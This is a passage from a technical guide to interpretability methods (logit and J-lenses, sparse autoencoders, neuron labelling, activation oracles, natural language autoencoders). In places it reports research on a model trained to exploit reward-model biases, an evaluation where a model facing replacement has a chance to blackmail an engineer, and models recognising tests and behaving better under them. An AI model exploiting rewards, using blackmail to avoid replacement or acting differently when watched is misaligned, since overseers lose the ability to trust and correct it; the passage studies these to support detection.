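A lens can lead an investigator to explanations they hadn't considered. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the model described earlier, which Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of the models that scored it. Just before the trained model answered ordinary questions, such as "What is 17 times 23?", "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens. Neither word appeared when they applied the J-lens to a comparison model without the hidden goal, or when they applied the logit lens to the trained model. Nanda was impressed, but cautions that such training may make a model represent its narrow subject all the time, which would make the goal unusually easy to find.

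He expects the J-lens to be useful for generating hypotheses, but also to produce many false positives, and it may miss important things. False positives are likely because there is so much output to search. Reading ten tokens at each of 25 layers for a 100-token prompt produces 25,000 entries, and anyone looking for something suspicious among them will probably find it. It helps to choose the list of words beforehand and count how often they appear on comparable harmless prompts or in a comparison model.

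### What a list of tokens leaves out

Many concepts have no token of their own. When Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the J-lens returned "black", which could also mean the colour. "Photosynthesis" appeared as "phot". The lens found concepts much less often when their names had more tokens.

The vocabulary also differs between models. Qwen has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Nanda's team found this token in the readouts for ambiguous sentences such as puns and crossword clues. Suppressing it and three similar tokens made the model less likely to recognise the wordplay. These results are preliminary and come from a few hand-picked prompts. An English-language model that represents the same idea may have no single token that would reveal it.

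Gurnee and colleagues describe a "template lens" that handles longer words. For each of about 12,700 common words, they collected passages in which that word would naturally come next, averaged the activations at the end of those passages, and adjusted the average to distinguish it from those of other words. The lens returned "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" in full. But someone must still choose the vocabulary beforehand, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips intermediate steps and shows the answer. Methods that train a second model to describe an activation in free text can reveal more, but they take more compute and their descriptions may be confabulated.

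Even with a perfect vocabulary, a reading wouldn't show how the concepts relate. If it gives "spider", "legs" and "eight", the model could be representing a spider with eight legs or eight spiders. Some readings also make no sense to people, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether these are noise, concepts without a single-token name or content they failed to recognise.

Other content, such as the exact texture of a surface in a photograph, may have no word. The lens still returns a ranked list, because some token always has the highest score. As described earlier, Krojer and colleagues found fitting words for image tokens more often by searching stored caption activations than by using the model's fixed vocabulary. So a poor list of tokens can result from the choice of vocabulary even when the activation has meaningful content.

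## Making an inventory of neurons and features

An inventory of a network's parts can be used without a hypothesis, unlike a probe, which requires a named concept, or a lens, which requires a vocabulary. Researchers list the parts, describe what each one responds to, and search the descriptions. The parts can be neurons, which the network already has, or features, which a second network extracts from the activations. Researchers turned from single neurons to extracted features because the neurons' responses seemed too mixed to describe, but some returned to neurons in 2026.

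### Why single neurons looked unreadable

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to things that seem unrelated. The best-known example is a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When this unit is active, an investigator can't tell from its value alone which of the two is in the picture.

A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them directions that aren't at right angles to each other. Suppose a layer has two units but has to represent three features:

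A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only A is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A later layer that replaces negative numbers with zero recovers A exactly. When A and B are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the layer recovers both features at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel to (0, 0) and the layer recovers none of them. This arrangement therefore suits features that rarely occur together. It also makes units polysemantic, since the first unit has the value −0.5 for both B and C, even if they are unrelated.

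Polysemanticity and superposition are easy to confuse. *MonoQPM* (2026), which describes a way to split an image classifier's polysemantic features into separate concepts, uses "polysemanticity" for neurons that respond to unrelated concepts and "superposition" for computation along overlapping directions. Polysemanticity can occur without superposition, so a polysemantic unit isn't proof of superposition.

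### Extracting features with a sparse autoencoder

To separate overlapping features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which builds on what Barez and colleagues describe as decades of work on sparse coding. An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of amounts, f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative and most of them zero. The decoder holds a dictionary with one direction for each amount. It multiplies each direction by its amount and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, ĥ. Training adjusts both parts over a large collection of activations to minimise

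|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, with weight λ, that discourages the SAE from using many entries at once.

For example, suppose the dictionary contains d₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) and d₂ = (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2, where dividing by √2 gives d₂ a length of 1. Our usual activation, h = (2, 0, 1, −1), has a strength of 2 along d₁ and about 1.41 along d₂. With these amounts, the decoder produces

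2 × (1, 0, 0, 0) + 1.41 × (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71) = (2, 0, 1, −1)

which is exactly h. Anyone who can find out what d₁ and d₂ stand for can now describe h with two labels.

If the dictionary lacks d₂, the best reconstruction is (2, 0, 0, 0). The squared length of h is 4 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the missing part, (0, 0, 1, −1), has squared length 2, so the reconstruction loses a third of the squared length. An investigator can tell from this figure that something is missing, but not whether it was a concept, pieces of several concepts or noise.

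The penalty can also hide a feature that the dictionary does contain. Because d₁ and d₂ are at right angles, the amounts that minimise the total are each λ/2 lower than the exact ones, or zero if the result would be negative. With λ = 1, they are 1.5 and 0.91. With λ = 3, they are 0.5 and 0, so the second feature disappears from the description of h. A design called TopK drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest amounts, but it also loses the second feature if it keeps only one.

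The training objective does not require entries to be meaningful to people. It favours directions that reconstruct activations efficiently, and people have to find out afterwards which of these correspond to recognisable concepts.

In early work, researchers at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and they later extracted about 34 million from Claude 3 Sonnet, as *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) recounts. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, describes features for immunology, coding errors and the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic boosted the bridge feature throughout the model's processing, the chatbot mentioned the bridge in its answers whatever the question. This is good evidence that the feature affects the output, but it covers only one feature out of millions.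 According to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged at the time that mapping features didn't explain all of the model's computations or by itself show any gain in safety.

### Labelling the entries automatically

Nobody can write millions of labels by hand, so researchers have language models write them. The same procedure works for neurons and SAE features. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used it in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* to label every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. In each of the model's 32 layers, the MLP expands a token's residual stream into 14,336 numbers, one per neuron, before adding its result back, so the model has 458,752 neurons in total.

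A neuron in this model can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, because its value is the product of two numbers:

SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z)

Here z is the token's residual stream, w₁ and w₂ are weights, and SiLU(x) is x times sigmoid(x). If the two dot products are 2 and −3, for example, SiLU(2) is 1.76 and the neuron's value is −5.28. The two ends of the range, or poles, can respond to different things. One neuron that Choi and colleagues found had its lowest values on text about places in the Pacific Northwest and its highest on words such as "Eastern" and "east". They therefore labelled each pole separately, as follows:

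1. Run a large collection of chats and web pages through the model, and save the excerpts on which the pole is most active.
2. Show a language model 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the most active tokens marked, and ask what they have in common. Do this 25 times with different selections.
3. Give each proposed label to a second language model, the simulator. Using only the label, it predicts how active the neuron will be on every token of some new excerpts. Twenty of these excerpts excite the neuron strongly and five are random.
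4. Score each label by the correlation between the predicted and actual values, and keep the label with the highest score.

Suppose a neuron's values for "dog", "wolf", "car" and "tree" are 10, 10, 0 and 0. The simulator might predict 10, 0, 0 and 0 from the label "dogs", which gives a correlation of 0.58. It might predict all four values correctly from "dogs and wolves", which gives a correlation of 1. Including random excerpts lowers the scores of labels that are too broad, such as "words in English", because the simulator would predict high values for those excerpts too.

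It is important to generate many candidate labels because most of them can be bad. For one neuron, a label about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, while a label listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Both might sound reasonable to someone who had seen only a few excerpts.

The final labels had an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels that people wrote for some of the same neurons. The automatic labels cost about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model. Automatic labelling is therefore affordable and about as good as human labelling by this measure, but neither method is very precise. A correlation of 0.61 means the predictions account for only about 37% of the variation in a neuron's values.

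The score is also a weak test of how well a label fits moderate activations, because most test excerpts come from the top of the neuron's range. The earlier unit that reached 10 for dog snouts and 7 for brown carpets could get a high score with the label "dog snouts". Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour they want to explain sometimes depends on these lower values. *EIS XIII* similarly argues that the method Anthropic used on Claude 3 Sonnet seems prone to known interpretability illusions, which Anthropic's paper didn't discuss.

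A neuron can have more than one meaning even when its label scores highly on an automated test. *DUNE* (2026) presents three neurons from a small Gemma 3 model whose labels scored 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93. The neuron whose label scored 0.93 responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. DUNE's method split each neuron into 19 to 24 subunits, some of which had narrower patterns, such as sports scores or cell biology, but the automated test covered only 18 of the 67 subunits.

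### Browsing and searching a published inventory

An investigator working on a popular open model may not need to build an inventory. Neuronpedia, an open-source site created by Johnny Lin, lets users search more than 50 million features and other directions from many models. By comparison, Anthropic's inventory of Claude 3 Sonnet alone had about 34 million features.

Newer collections include Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind built for Gemma 3, and Alibaba's Qwen Scope. Independent researchers have contributed SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input.

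Neuronpedia offers two kinds of search. The first takes a phrase and finds features whose labels have a similar meaning. It is quick but misses features with bad labels. The second runs a passage supplied by the user through the model and returns the features that were most active. This works even when the labels are wrong, so it is often the better place to start. Someone who wants to know how a model represents threats could enter several threatening messages and polite ones on the same subjects, then look for features that are active only on the threats.

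Each feature has its own page, which gives:

- the passages on which it was most active;
- the output tokens it makes more likely;
- its activation density, which is how often it is active;
- a box for trying new text.

The density is a quick check on the label. If a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" is active on one token in a hundred, it must also respond to many other things, because ordinary text rarely mentions the bridge. For a stricter test, the user can type sentences into the box that should activate the feature if the label is right, and similar ones that shouldn't, such as sentences about other bridges or other places in San Francisco.

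A correct label can still mislead someone looking for something specific. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* gives the example of a neuron that encodes both competitive sports and strategic competition. It might be active when a model processes text about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, regardless of the moral content. Anyone looking for moral reasoning could easily mistake the neuron for part of it.

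### Features that split, go missing or change between runs

A dictionary isn't a neutral list of what a network represents. Barez and colleagues list several known failures of SAEs, including entries that never activate, duplicates, features that split, features that other features absorb, and results that change between training runs.

Splitting happens partly because some concepts don't lie along a single direction. *The world inside neural networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes evidence that language models represent days of the week and months of the year as loops. Suppose the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle and an SAE can use only one entry to represent each month. With four entries, 90 degrees apart, four months match exactly and the other eight are 30 degrees from the nearest entry. Each of those eight loses 25% of its squared length, so the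 average loss across all twelve is about 17%, which falls to zero with twelve entries.

The small dictionary has four features, each covering three neighbouring months, and the large one has twelve, one for each month. Neither is wrong, so the number of features depends on which dictionary is used. Neither dictionary shows that the months form a loop.

The same example shows how two runs can disagree. If all four entries turn by 30 degrees, they match a different four months exactly and the average loss is still 17%. Both sets do equally well on the objective, so the random starting point may decide which one the SAE learns. An investigator can train several SAEs and check whether a feature appears in most of them. If it appears in only one, it may result from how that SAE happened to divide things up.

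Absorption can make a feature miss some of the inputs it appears to represent. Suppose two perpendicular directions represent "animal" and "spider". A text about spiders contains both, so its activation is (1, 1). Using two entries to rebuild this activation incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single entry that points along (1, 1) also rebuilds it exactly, with a penalty of only 1.41λ, so training favours it. The "animal" entry then stays at zero for spiders. Its top examples may all be about dogs and horses, so inspecting them would not reveal the problem.

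These problems occurred in practice. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that teams mapping the same model reported different results, and that features often looked less precise on closer inspection. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also activate on anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or on apparently unrelated text.

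An untrained network is a useful baseline here, as it is for probes, because the usual summary scores for an SAE often can't distinguish features the network learned from patterns already in its input. If an SAE trained on a randomly initialised copy of the network gets similar scores, those scores are weak evidence about what training added.

### When a simple probe does better

SAEs have also disappointed as detectors. According to Astral Codex Ten, by 2025 attempts to use them for practical tasks such as detecting lies had generally failed to outperform simpler methods. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with two staff members from Goodfire, which builds such tools, covers why SAE features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal information. In the HARP tests described earlier,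 simple directions built from contrasting sentences also beat an SAE at detecting named concepts.

One likely reason is that an SAE discards part of the activation. For example, the earlier probe for complaints gave h a probability of 73%, partly because of its third unit. The reconstruction without d₂ is (2, 0, 0, 0), so that unit is zero and the probability falls to 50%. Retraining the probe on reconstructions can't recover the lost information.

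A probe on the raw activations is therefore the sensible first choice for a concept that someone can name and label. This comparison doesn't count against using SAEs to find concepts that nobody has named. An investigator can use an SAE to find a candidate, then collect examples and train a probe for it. Researchers have also used SAE features in audits, where they may not know what they are looking for.

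SAEs have also found some commercial use. Goodfire lists a 2025 research project that used probes on SAE features to detect personal information for Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer. However, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects that no single tool will dominate, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He favours methods that look for groups of related directions in the residual stream, so that a rabbit's ears and face can occupy different places within one "rabbit" feature. He thinks MLPs are already fairly easy to work with, which is one reason to look at their neurons again.

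### Going back to neurons

An inventory of neurons doesn't require training a dictionary, so researchers don't have to choose a dictionary size or worry that training it again would give a different list. But the neurons may not be clear enough to be useful.

Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Roughly, this means that explaining a behaviour needn't take more neurons than SAE features. They traced which neurons contributed to particular outputs and found that about 100 were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. For questions like the earlier one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

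This is good evidence that neurons can be a practical starting point for explaining a chosen behaviour. It doesn't show that each of those neurons has only one meaning, since a neuron can contribute to verb agreement and also have an unrelated role in other contexts.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, makes a bolder claim in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. He co-wrote the 2020 work that made the cat-and-car unit famous. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi quotes his new explanation that the unit detects a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also excite the unit, while round shapes inhibit it.

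Almost any two things have something in common, so a shared description found afterwards is weak evidence. It is stronger if it also predicts new cases. The V shape fits some cases that "cats and cars" doesn't, including the pool table, and the Hindustan Times reports that a dobermann's face doesn't excite the unit. A better test would be to choose new pictures by their shape before measuring the unit's response. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to say that the unit still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature.

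Cammarata argues that most apparent polysemanticity has a similar explanation, which he calls recursive generalisation. As a neuron develops during training, it picks up new meanings related to the ones it already has. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Another responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. Superposition would instead predict that unrelated meanings share a neuron because they rarely occur together.

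### What the 90% figure measures

Based on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. The technical companion paper had not yet been published when IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* covered his essay, so outsiders had no detailed account of the language-model experiments to check.

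Some readers compared the 90% with a much lower figure from 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI. The table sets out the three estimates.

| Year | Model | What the researchers assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Its 307,200 neurons, with GPT-4 writing and testing the labels | 1.7% interpreted |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons, with newer AI tools | About 70% have one main meaning |
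| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles, in a preliminary audit | About 90% have one main job |

The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and tools, count different things and use different standards for success. Counting poles instead of neurons can make a large difference by itself. If every neuron had one clear function at its positive end and an unrelated one at its negative end, no neuron would have a single meaning, but 100% of the poles would. Mowshowitz, who considers the work solid, also says the two figures aren't directly comparable.

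Sampling can't explain the gap between the two figures for GPT-2 XL, because with a random sample of 500, chance would shift the 70% by only about four percentage points either way. Better tools could explain much of it, since the 2023 result depended on how well GPT-4 could write a label and then predict activations from it. But having one main meaning is also an easier standard to meet than having a label that predicts the neuron's values. A neuron with one main meaning could still lack such a label if offshoots of that meaning account for much of its activity.

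Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

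Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be reasonable, because labeling a neuron is much less than understanding what the network does with it. Nanda's objection concerns the same gap. He worries that even if people can understand some of what a neuron does, they will struggle to guarantee that they understand all of it. In the Hindustan Times's example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside a neuron for socks. Labels for single neurons wouldn't reveal this, and there are too many combinations to check. The neurons in Llama 3.1 8B form about 105 billion pairs, before counting groups of three or more.

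Even a small share of unexplained neurons can leave many behaviours only partly explained. If a behaviour depends on 100 neurons, as verb agreement did in Arora and colleagues' study, and 3% of neurons are unexplained, the chance that at least one of the 100 is unexplained is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. This assumes that the unexplained neurons are spread evenly, but they could be mostly unimportant, or they could be the ones that matter most to someone looking for concealed behaviour.

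In 2021, OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* reported that most neurons in one version of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, were easy to interpret. One responded to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. But OpenAI cautioned that analysing single neurons couldn't fully document the model's behaviour. Chris Olah of Anthropic, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, has suggested that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

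Cammarata expects gaps in the inventory to become easier to fill as it grows, because each neuron that people understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, just as solved clues help with the rest of a crossword. He therefore thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out one concept, such as deception. His strongest conclusion, which he calls highly speculative, is that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs.

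## Asking a second model to describe an activation

An inventory turns an activation into a list of labels, and the reader has to work out how they fit together. Another approach is to give the activation to a second language model, which describes it in sentences. Anyone can read the description, but it is hard to tell whether the description reflects the activation or the second model's guesses.

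### Putting an activation into a prompt

The first methods of this kind needed no training. An investigator can write a prompt with a placeholder, such as "In one sentence, X means", and replace the model's starting numbers for X with an activation recorded while the model read some other text. The model then completes the sentence as if the activation were a word. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, work roughly like this, although some versions insert the activation at a later layer.

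In normal use, a model never receives activations from its middle layers as input, so ordinary training doesn't teach it to interpret them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that models without extra training for this scored close to chance on seven classification tasks, but suspect that the wording of the prompts was partly responsible.

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains a second model to answer questions about the first model's activations. Researchers give the first model a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and record its activations during a conversation. They then write questions about the assistant, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" They know the answers because they know the instruction, so they can train the second model to give those answers when it sees only the activations.

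### Training an activation oracle

Karvonen and colleagues extended this training to many more tasks and called the result an activation oracle. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under inspection. Its prompt contains the number of the layer the activations came from, one placeholder for each activation, and a question.

The activations enter early in the oracle, at layer 1 (counting from 0). If p is the oracle's own list of numbers at a placeholder and v is the activation to interpret, the new list is

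p′ = p + |p| × v/|v|

Suppose p = (0, 3, 0, 4), which has length 5, and v is our usual activation, (2, 0, 1, −1), which has length 2.45. Scaling v to length 5 gives (4.08, 0, 2.04, −2.04), and adding this to p gives p′ = (4.08, 3, 2.04, 1.96). The scaling lets the same oracle accept activations from any layer, or the difference between two activations, without adjustment. Like cosine similarity, the scaling ignores the length of v, so (4, 0, 2, −2) would give the oracle the same input.

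The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Predict the tokens just before or after the activations, in web text and chats |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, for example about sentiment, verb tense or whether a statement is true |
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | Answer the LatentQA questions about an assistant's instructions |

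Context prediction needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like. It also seems to help with other tasks. On Qwen3-8B, Karvonen and colleagues trained one oracle on all three tasks and another without context prediction, using 400,000 examples for each. The oracle trained on all three did better on most measures, and training on the full million examples improved the results further.

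An oracle can answer questions that nobody trained a probe for, but an investigator still has to think of the question. The question also hints at an answer. If the investigator asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, "yes" may be a plausible guess whatever the activation contains.

### Descriptions that can be turned back into activations

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed it at Anthropic from two modified copies of the target model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Its output is AR(z). Training adjusts both models to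 minimise

E|h − AR(z)|²

where E means the average over many activations and over the descriptions that the verbaliser might write for each. Before training, the researchers scale every activation to length 1.

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation:

FVE = 1 − E|h − AR(z)|² / E|h − h̄|²

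Here h̄ is the average activation. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they are equally common. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each to the average is 0.5. If the reconstructor turns the description of the first into (0.96, 0.28), the squared error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08. If the squared error for the second is also 0.08, the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84.

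The verbaliser and reconstructor start as copies of the target model, and an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense when it receives an activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used supervised training before this stage. They cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would most need at that point to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learned to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Opus had seen the text but not the activations, so the verbaliser was learning to imitate Opus's guesses about what the target model was processing.

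The next stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no summaries. For the open models, each step works as follows:

1. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one.
3. Each description gets a reward, which is higher when the squared error is lower.
4. Training makes descriptions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
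5. The reconstructor also learns from the same descriptions, by comparing its output with the true activation.

For example, if four descriptions gave errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, training would make the first two more likely. A penalty keeps the verbaliser from moving too far from the language it started with. By the end of training, the FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions had also become more useful for predicting known facts about the text and the model's behaviour, although some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%.

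One investigation shows the advantage of not needing a question. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions had referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". An investigator with an oracle would probably not have thought to ask about Russian. In five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

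### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a description true

The loss measures how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original, not whether the description is true. If the verbaliser swapped the words "cat" and "dog" in its descriptions and the reconstructor had learned the same swap, the loss would be as low as with the correct words, even though every description of a cat or dog would be false.

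Starting from readable summaries makes a hidden code less likely, but the objective doesn't rule it out. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished NLAs for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the information doesn't depend much on the exact wording. The descriptions could still be false, because a false claim stays false when paraphrased.

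A description may also contain enough information to identify an activation without being accurate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that reconstruction tests only whether the description contains that information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment that tested identification and accuracy separately. When a model had to choose between the true account of an activation and accounts of other activations, it picked the true one in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent account of the same activation with one, two or four claims made false, it picked the true one only 56% to 64% of the time (chance was 50%).

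Some true information earns no reward. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Without a description, the reconstructor might guess (1, 0). The squared errors would be 0, 4, 2 and 2, an average of 2. A correct description of the activation as horizontal leaves only the first two possible. The errors for the same guess are then 0 and 4, so the average is still 2, and no other guess of length 1 does better.

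Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. Knowing that the activation is horizontal now helps, because it rules out vertical activations that could also have produced the noisy copy. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth of unsupported claims. They acknowledge that it can still reward unsupported wording.

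Better reconstruction can even make a description less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B for 500 steps, testing them throughout. Results on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions revealed less about when a book was written and how the model might have solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions may have replaced information that helped reconstruction little with information that helped it more.

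### How much of a description is invented

Confabulation is the most serious practical problem with these descriptions. In one case, the source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description was correct that the text ended with someone's real name, but it contained three different names, all wrong.

Lek and colleagues tested whether descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models were informative and accurate. A judge model, given only the descriptions, first answered questions about the source text and picked its true continuation from ten options. Another judge then checked each claim in the descriptions against the text.

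| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

So a description can be very informative as a whole even when most of its individual claims lack support. But the last column doesn't measure how many claims are false about the activation. If a model expects a word to come next, a description that mentions that word may be correct even though the word isn't in the text.

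It isn't clear whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training for the Claude models. But Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA's claims about the theme of a text were more often right than its claims about names, quotations or other details. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description might correctly identify the subject but name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The false claims were usually still related to the text. It is therefore safer to read an NLA for its themes, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends. But this pattern comes from claims about the text, which anyone can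 check, and it is unknown whether it also holds for claims about what the model is thinking.

### Looking for signs that a model suspects a test

One way to use an unreliable instrument is to compare its readings under different conditions instead of trusting any single reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Sometimes it writes that it suspects a test, but it could also suspect one without saying so.

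For each transcript from Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. Another model then judged whether each description showed awareness of a test. A transcript counted as aware if at least one of its descriptions did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the judge agreed with them on 97%.

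Nobody can observe what the model actually believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure moved in the expected direction under three manipulations:

- Comparing 16 evaluations with real use. Measured awareness was above 5% on 10 of the evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.
- Adding or subtracting a direction for "this is a test", which they built from contrasting prompts. Measured awareness rose and fell as predicted on all six evaluations they tried.
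- Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

According to Anthropic's summary, the measure was positive for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, and for 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding. It was positive for less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. The researchers chose 5% as an approximate noise level because 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work were positive, and both were about designing evaluations. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 14%.

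Together, these results are good evidence that the NLA picks up something related to testing, but weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. The judge counted a description as aware if it mentioned a question in the style of GPQA, a well-known set of science problems, but a model could recognise that style without concluding that someone was testing it. In the second manipulation, the NLA mentions testing after researchers add a direction for testing to the activations. This shows that the NLA can detect that direction, but not that the model believes it is being tested when nothing is added. The third manipulation is the most relevant to belief, but its results were also the noisiest.

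The percentages also depend on the number of tokens. If one description in 1,000 were a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 5% with 50 tokens (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) and about 39% with 500. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not as the probability that a model believes it is being evaluated.

The NLA can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. The NLA's descriptions showed awareness in fewer transcripts than the model's written reasoning did. Sampling explains part of this gap. If the model writes its suspicion in 20 tokens of a 4,000-token response, 50 random tokens will miss all 20 about 78% of the time. But descriptions of tokens right next to the written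 suspicion showed no awareness either, and the researchers don't know why. A low rate of detected awareness therefore doesn't establish that a model is unaware of a test.

### Recovering nearby text

Oracles have a further problem called text inversion. An oracle can infer the words near an activation and answer from those, without using any information about the model's reasoning. More than half of its training consists of predicting nearby tokens, which teaches it to recover this text. Suppose a model writes "I should check the last digit. Wait," and an investigator asks an oracle why the model is hesitating. The answer "It is unsure about the last digit" may seem to reveal the model's reasoning, but it may only paraphrase the previous sentence.

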